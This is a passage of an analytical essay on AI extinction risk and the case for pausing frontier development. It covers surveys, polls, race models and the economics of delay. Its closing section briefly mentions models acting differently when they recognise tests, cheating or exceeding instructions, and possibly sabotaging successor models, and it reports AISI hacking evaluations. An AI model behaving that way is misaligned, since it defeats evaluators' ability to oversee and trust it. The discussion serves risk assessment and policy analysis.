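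AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the median as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. Opinion probably moved less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, and 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave 10% or more in 2024, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above.

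The estimates also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from how the questions are worded. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions at random. In 2023, the median was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about disaster caused by human inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause disaster and cannot be likelier than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also mentions another team that got a median of 2% on a question similar to one for which AI Impacts got 5%.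 Forecasts of dates are inconsistent too. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not expect a 50% chance of automating every occupation until 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and the subject is much closer to the respondents' own expertise than extinction is.

A second difficulty is the low response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that people who think little of AI risk are less likely to open such a survey. Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Worried people responding in greater numbers therefore cannot explain the result.

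Researchers who dismiss the risk may have been less likely to respond, which might still explain some of the result. Grace roughly guesses, from a tiny informal poll, that they could make up 10% of those who did not reply. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble those who took part, the true median would be near the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that in 2023 the answer at that percentile was still 5% on one of her two sets of extinction questions. Non-response bias would have to be considerably worse than she thinks to remove the concern.

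The survey also underrepresents people who work on the newest models, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried have no reason to learn about them.

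### Forecasters and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited subject specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates did not move much closer together.

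The individual forecasts behind these medians also vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts them into yearly risks. When these are added up to 2100, leaving out anyone who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts run from about one in a million to about 37%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is weak evidence about a question that resolves in 2100. The specialists have no comparable record, and someone who already believes AI is dangerous is more likely to become a specialist in its dangers. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT.

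FRI continues to survey experts and forecasters, and in late spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, concluded from FRI's work that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worrying. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

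High percentages often refer to something much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave estimates and could revise them over several rounds. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. But the study counted either a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. The hijacked-computer network that Amodei fears could cause such a loss without killing anybody.

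### What the public wants

Polls can show whether people want to take the risk, though not how large it is. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported pausing advanced development and permanently banning superintelligence, while 25% were opposed. A few days later, Public First, polling for Politico, asked people in six countries whether AI was already good enough and its development should pause, or whether development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. In each country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

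The American figure was 47.7%, about 20 points below the support that Data for Progress found. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Public First reminded people of what they would give up, while Data for Progress polled only likely voters and made them accept or reject a temporary pause and a permanent ban together.

Results also vary with the question. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Interfax, *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*). About half still want a pause when the pollster mentions its downsides.

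The argument about China has less public support than its prominence in Washington suggests. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. Trump voters are more divided. Public First found that 44% of them supported a pause and 40% supported carrying on, and nearly half said the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

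It is less clear how much this matters to people. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of chatbot users in the same survey found the technology helpful, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) observes that most people hear such warnings and go on as before. Votes against data centres are also not the same as votes against training. About 33 of some 45 local measures in November 2026 restricted data centres, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes them mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

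Politicians have claimed more from the polls than the questions support. In a column for The Atlantic, Sanders wrote that 91% of Americans want safeguards on AI, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Inshe.tv, which relays the column, cites no poll for these figures. Two of these numbers appear elsewhere, but for different questions. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% favor safety over competition and that 73% worry AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. An earlier column by Sanders, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, gives 74% as the share of people who think the government is doing too little to regulate AI.

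The claim about survival is plausible if the question was whether AI could possibly threaten humanity, but a figure of 73% would greatly exaggerate how many people expect AI to destroy it. In Public First's American results, reported in 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and another 15% saw a very small one. Only 17% thought it almost certain.

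### Nuclear and aviation standards

Other industries have numerical limits for catastrophic accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation regulators require the chance that an aircraft system's failure causes a catastrophe to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times the nuclear benchmark. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is, per year, about half the nuclear benchmark, and extinction would be far worse than core damage, which need not kill anyone.

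The comparison with nuclear reactors is a fair reply to anyone who calls a one per cent chance of extinction small, but it is imperfect. The nuclear benchmark applies to each reactor, so about 400 reactors running exactly at the limit would have a core accident somewhere roughly every 25 years. Societies accept this because the damage is limited and engineers learn from each accident, as aviation engineers do from crashes. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so the tolerable frequency should be far lower.

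Nuclear engineers can also estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other tested parts. Physicists in the 1940s could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has equations for the behaviour of a superintelligence. A calculated probability of one in 10,000 is not directly comparable with a researcher's hunch of one in ten, which could be a thousand times too high or several times too low.

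Familiarity also distorts people's sense of these risks. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", and gave the example of people who think flying is more dangerous than driving. This is a reason to distrust public alarm as a measure of danger, but it is a weak argument for relaxed rules, because strict rules are one reason flying is safe.

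The largest difference is in the benefits. Some developers think AI might abolish disease, and that could justify some extra risk, just as a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation far more dangerous than any flight. Nuclear regulators never have to decide how much extra risk to accept for a benefit that large, because no one expects another power station to provide one.

### The break-even sum

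If AI could save lives on a large scale, delaying it would cost lives. The case for speed is easiest to test on the assumption kindest to it, that advanced AI would end all deaths from every cause on the day it arrived. About 62 million people die each year out of a population of 8.2 billion. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. Against that, it would save 8.2 billion lives multiplied by whatever it took off the probability of extinction. The two are equal when

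reduction in the probability of extinction = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0076

or about three quarters of a percentage point. If a year's delay cuts the risk by more than that, it saves more lives than it costs. For a six-week pause the figure is about 0.09 points, and for the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted it is about 0.38. (The deaths during a delay are avoidable only if the AI turns out well, so the bar is slightly lower when the danger is high. With a 10% chance of extinction it is about 0.69 points for a year.)

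How demanding this is depends on the initial risk. The table uses the medians above and treats AI Impacts' figures as if they referred only to extinction.

| Chance of extinction without a pause | Share of it that six weeks must remove | Share of it that a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 23% | more than all of it |
| 3% (AI specialists, 2022) | 3% | 25% |
| 5% (AI Impacts, 2023) | 2% | 15% |
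| 10% (AI Impacts, 2024) | 1% | 8% |

A superforecaster who accepts the assumption about deaths should therefore reject a year's pause even if it would make AI perfectly safe. For someone who accepts the researchers' latest median, the pause would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a thirteenth of the danger. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, so he would presumably expect a pause to remove more than that.

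The surveys estimate how large the risk is, but the calculation depends on how much a pause would change it. The closest evidence is AI Impacts' question about which pace of development would make researchers most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, Portfolio reports. A smaller and more recent survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews found nearly 40% in favour of slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Researchers who agree that the danger is real can evidently disagree about whether delay would reduce it, which depends partly on what rivals do in the meantime.

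Under less generous assumptions about AI's benefits, a smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay. Existing models and ordinary medical research would continue to save lives during a pause, and no AI could end every death at once. If AI instead prevented half of all deaths and gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took forty years from the average person, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just over 0.09 percentage points, an eighth of the earlier figure. But this calculation leaves out the pain, poverty and drudgery that AI might relieve among people who would not have died.

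### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about both the risks and the benefits of superintelligence. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", namely ageing. In one of his examples, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it is built and they survive, because medicine would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it would then raise average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

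That figure applies to a choice between superintelligence soon and no superintelligence ever. Someone deciding on a pause is choosing between having it now and having it somewhat later, so the risk of waiting is the much smaller chance of dying in the meantime. Bostrom addresses this choice with more elaborate models that include how quickly safety research progresses, how much people discount the future and how much better life would be after superintelligence. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

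Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the practical advice as hurrying at first and perhaps slowing down at the very end. This fits Amodei's argument that researchers learn most from the most capable models. But developers can only stop just before the dangerous stage if they recognise that it is near, and a model can be stolen or misbehave in training before anyone decides to deploy it. Bostrom also accepts that the best date could be decades later if medicine found another way to extend life, because far fewer people would then die while waiting.

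Clark quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Everyone alive now would die eventually, but their children would not all die with them. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, old enough to gain a good deal from a cure for ageing, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

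Counting future generations changes the result. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than settling space sooner. If humanity could one day settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of happy people, every year of delay would lose a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom considered any likely delay tiny by comparison, while extinction would lose the whole future. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a year's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

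Even a much more modest future strengthens the case for delay. If about 130 million children were born each year for the next thousand years, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives as well as ending 8.2 billion. The reduction in extinction risk needed for a year's delay to break even would fall from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.045. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create a person harms anyone, and would leave these lives out. They would still have to explain why the end of humanity would not matter, apart from the deaths of those alive at the time.

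Bostrom's conclusion changed between 2003 and 2026 mainly because he counted different people's interests. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set the impersonal view aside to keep the paper from getting longer. He told a critic in the comments that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach. Anyone who cites the paper as a general case for speed therefore claims more than Bostrom does.

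### How much risk prosperity would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks at income instead of lifespan. He imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. While the AI runs, incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year brings a 1% chance of extinction. The society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. Jones assumes that people begin by valuing a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

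The answer depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the society should run the AI for 40 years and accept about a one in three chance of extinction in return for incomes about 55 times higher. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%.

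The reason is that people have more to lose and less to gain as they grow richer. In the second case, well-being can never rise more than one sixth above its starting level, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a 14% chance of extinction. Economists often consider the second case at least as realistic as the first. Jones notes that longer lives change the result, because extra years do not lose value the way extra income does. Developers can therefore make a stronger case for taking a large risk by promising cures than by promising growth.

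His 1% a year is an illustration, with no more evidence behind it than the survey answers. The model is more useful for showing that two people can agree on every fact about AI and still differ eightfold on how much risk to take. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, which surprised its author, and that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. If that is right, the person who decides to train a model may be willing to take more risk than is good for humanity.

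### Consent

Even if the expected benefits of training outweighed the risks, a company would not necessarily be entitled to take those risks. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against their will commits an assault, even if the operation would probably have saved them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". His complaint is partly about who decides to take the risk, and it would still apply if the odds were good.

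Adding up lives also hides how much people's interests differ. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one in 20 chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old has about one in 10,000. If AI really would end all deaths, the 80-year-old should want a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points, while a cut of a hundredth of a point would be enough for the child. A developer who relies on the average of 0.76 points is choosing a single threshold on behalf of both.

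An obvious reply is that people routinely impose risks on one another. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft endanger people on the ground. If everyone could veto such risks, nobody could build a power station. Nobody could impose a pause either, because on the assumptions of the break-even sum, some people who could have been saved would die during a pause, and they have not agreed to it. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which would count against the developer more than the regulator. But it is doubtful that this distinction could justify a pause regardless of how many preventable deaths it led to.

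The better answer is that societies permit these other risks through a procedure. Legislatures set speed limits, regulators license reactors, courts award compensation, and voters can dismiss the people responsible. Compensation is useless after an extinction, so society has to rely entirely on the decision made beforehand. For frontier training, company executives make much of that decision. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests.

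Polls can show that the public has not agreed to the risk, but they are a poor way to obtain its agreement because the answers vary so much with the wording of the questions. A legislature that had heard the evidence could consent on the public's behalf, even to a dangerous training run. The objection that the public has not consented would then lose most of its force within that country, but people in other countries would share the danger without having had a vote.

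## Models of competition: would a pause lower the risk or move it?

A pause is justified only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and a pause by one developer or country might barely reduce it. Rivals could use the time to catch up. Even if everyone paused, developers could resume with more chips and take one big step instead of several small ones. Economists and philosophers study these possibilities with models in which each competitor does the best it can, given what the others do. The models show what the effect of a pause depends on, but they cannot measure how dangerous AI is.

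### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

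A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, from s to s − ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because the winner's AI works only with probability s. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the probability of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

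(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A team in a crowded field will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with maximum enmity and μ = 2, meaning capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

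| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in this model because a team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win, and a leader that sees a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by e. When e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

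There are exceptions. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if it knows both. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and they seldom beat many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it in the table's two-team race cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

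By the same formulas, if one of five teams left for good, the risk in the table's first row would fall from 60% to 50%, because each remaining team would have a better chance of winning and so more reason to be careful. But the model's teams differ only in capability, so this result doesn't address Anthropic's defence of staying in the race, which is that it is more careful than its rivals. Also, no team would leave voluntarily at maximum enmity, since a team that dropped out would value every remaining outcome at zero.

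Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks because of their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that players took more risks when they were behind, and that the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just made one. These patterns need to be tested again, because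 the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

### When rivals can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, but real developers can speed up or slow down at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances in the background at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a possible disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk tends to grow with the gap.

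If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing stops being stable and each firm holds back out of self-interest. At levels in between, both racing and holding back are stable, so two otherwise identical industries could behave differently depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and by 10% a year when both move at half speed, in step with safety research. Slowing down is better for both firms if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10% a year, the difference between the two growth rates. The threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Anyone who also counted the lives lost would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Firms might therefore restrain themselves without a regulator, but perhaps only when the risk is already higher than the public would tolerate.

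Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for months can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding. *Racing to the Precipice* mostly finds that secrecy lowers the risk, because its teams choose a safety level only once. They use what they know about capabilities to decide how much risk to take, but they cannot react later if a rival cuts corners. When firms choose repeatedly, as frontier developers do, knowledge also lets each one check that the other is still holding back. Frontier developers also use models internally before releasing them, and this delay can hide their progress from rivals and make cheating more attractive.

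### Two payoff tables

Whether a country should pause first depends on what its rival would do in response. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. Higher numbers are better.

A prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

An assurance game, with payoffs from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, who call it a trust dilemma:

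| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing while the other country pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 12, more than the 10 from a mutual pause, so each country races whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. In the assurance game it is only 2, because even the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Each country then prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

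In both games, pausing against a rival that is certain to race is a mistake, since pausing earns 0 and racing earns 1. But in an assurance game, a country that visibly pauses first can persuade its rival to follow, and then neither has a reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would keep racing, so the country would gain nothing by pausing first.

A country in an assurance game also doesn't need to be certain that its rival will pause, and it needs less certainty when both sides gain more from a mutual pause. If p is the probability that B pauses, A can expect 10p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Pausing is better if p is more than one ninth, or about 11%. If a mutual pause were worth only 3, p would have to exceed one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect monitoring could be enough for a treaty on superintelligence.

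If the danger is great enough, a country should pause even if its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that this holds for both countries when losing control would be harmful enough. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary the size of the leader's advantage and the value of winning. Besides the two games above, they find a case in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Pausing would be right for the leader, given its own priorities, but it would not end the race.

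Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, believe that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are indirect signs of how much risk a president or general secretary would accept.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Americans who want to race for superintelligence often assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but argue that it makes the race much more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army would be just as hard to stop if its makers lost control of it. China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Even if everything went to plan, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power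 to end American democracy. A mutual pause would then be better than winning the race, which makes the situation an assurance game.

But one of their examples shows how a government might still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers these two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build superintelligence. The decision changes if an American pause or a treaty would reduce the 20% to less than 10%. It also changes for anyone who thinks human extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination, as long as China could control what it built.

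Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are much less optimistic that rivals would trust each other. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a voluntary halt. They consider such a treaty "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own programme.

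They do not want the United States to race for a monopoly either. They think China would sabotage the attempt, and they expect this threat to restrain both countries. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would risk rivals corrupting its training runs, hacking its cooling systems or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the payoff tables, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions.

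In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the threat is credible. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, and are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. They think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. But by then the rival might be close to success or might already have lost control.

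Some models arrive at a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the danger that both countries share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* assumes that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone must then become less secure, because the formula doesn't include any disaster that could strike both. Many politicians talk roughly this way, and they will act on their own view of the competition. So even if *The Manhattan Trap* is right about the danger, it could be wrong about what governments will do.

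### Would China overtake?

Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and conduct do not clearly suggest a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They warn that if Americans act on this story, China may feel compelled to race. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Although this is a company's plan and not a national programme, a company could still overtake a paused rival.

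How soon China could take the lead during an American pause depends on the present gap. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept to their usual pace, a six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead. After a year, China would be five months ahead. The estimate compares only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any that companies on either side are using internally. It also doesn't show whether Chinese companies have enough chips to lead, which is harder than following.

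The larger problem with this calculation is that it assumes Chinese progress is independent of American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and weights to steal. If half of China's progress came from these sources, a six-month American pause would shorten the American lead by three months instead of six.

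The figure of one half is only an illustration, and the true share would fall during a long pause, because China would have less to copy as it caught up. The argument therefore gives good support to an American pause of a few months but weak support to an indefinite one. It is also an argument against racing, because if China can copy American models, faster American progress speeds up China too. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that China may be more tempted to attack if security becomes good enough to prevent copying.

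Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could later give up part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms. They add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. Even on Aschenbrenner's view, a lead provides time for safety work only if the leader is willing to slow down, so he and people who want a pause disagree partly about when to do so.

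### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause that every country observed could still move the danger to a later date. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, was among those who argued in 2023 that a pause could backfire in this way. During the pause, companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep thinking of better methods. When it ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods, known as an overhang, at once.

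The compute used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If chips accumulate at that rate during a six-month pause, the first run afterwards could be about 2.2 times (√5) as large as the last one before it. If better methods also make each operation three times as productive every year, the effective increase would be about 3.9 times (√15) after a six-month pause and 225 times (15²) after a two-year pause.

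A jump of 3.9 times is not extraordinary, since the training run for Grok 4 used about 13 times as much compute as the one for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers would also be no further ahead at the end of the pause than if they had never stopped. But they would lose the models in between, which might have shown some dangerous behaviour while it was still fairly harmless. This loss seems modest for a six-month pause, but it is serious for a pause of several years and is a good reason to end such a pause gradually.

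The real jump would probably be smaller than these figures. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a strict pause would prevent many of the larger ones. Investors might also pay for fewer chips if nobody could use them to train a better model. If the number of chips grew threefold a year and efficiency grew 1.5-fold, the jump after six months would be about 2.1 times. But investment might not fall much, because companies could still earn money by running existing models for customers. In the simplest version of Lifland and colleagues' plan, companies would devote all their computing power to this.

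A regulator could also limit the first runs after a pause to small increases in size, with tests after each one. Pacing has the same advantage, since developers would still train the intermediate models, but more slowly. Either way, somebody would have to stop companies from using all the chips they had bought, which would be harder once the official pause was over.

### What the time would buy

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause works because safety research advances while capabilities stand still. If capabilities are ahead of safety by a year of full-speed development, and safety research moves at half that speed, safety research needs two years to catch up. Existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. If safety research stopped too, even a permanent pause would not close the gap.

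The speed of safety research without new models is therefore crucial, and it has probably increased since 2023. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 gave researchers very little to study, a year spent on the models of 2026 should teach them far more than a year spent on GPT-4. But a developer that stopped alone would probably also fall further behind than it would have in 2023. If AI now does much of the work of building its successors, a rival that carries on for six months will gain more ground.

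The extra time helps only if developers use it for safety. A company could instead spend the pause designing a larger model to train as soon as the pause ends. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that developers use the time for safety, and he also sees value in giving the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

Lifland and colleagues would try to prevent this by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, for safety work and to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would then help its competitors, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing. They also suggest a waiting period of perhaps nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research, which would give safety researchers time to find out whether the model was inclined to sabotage its successor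 before it could do so.

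## Laboratory tests: what models can do and how they behave

Developers, governments and non-profits test frontier models by giving them tasks under controlled conditions. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others show how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or exceed its instructions. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, at least under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Tests of behaviour can mislead because a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

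### Dangerous abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Completing so many steps requires high reliability. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

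AISI had planted a route through its earlier test networks for the models to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better defended network with no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network where a fictional company did its research, and AISI gave them no method for doing so.

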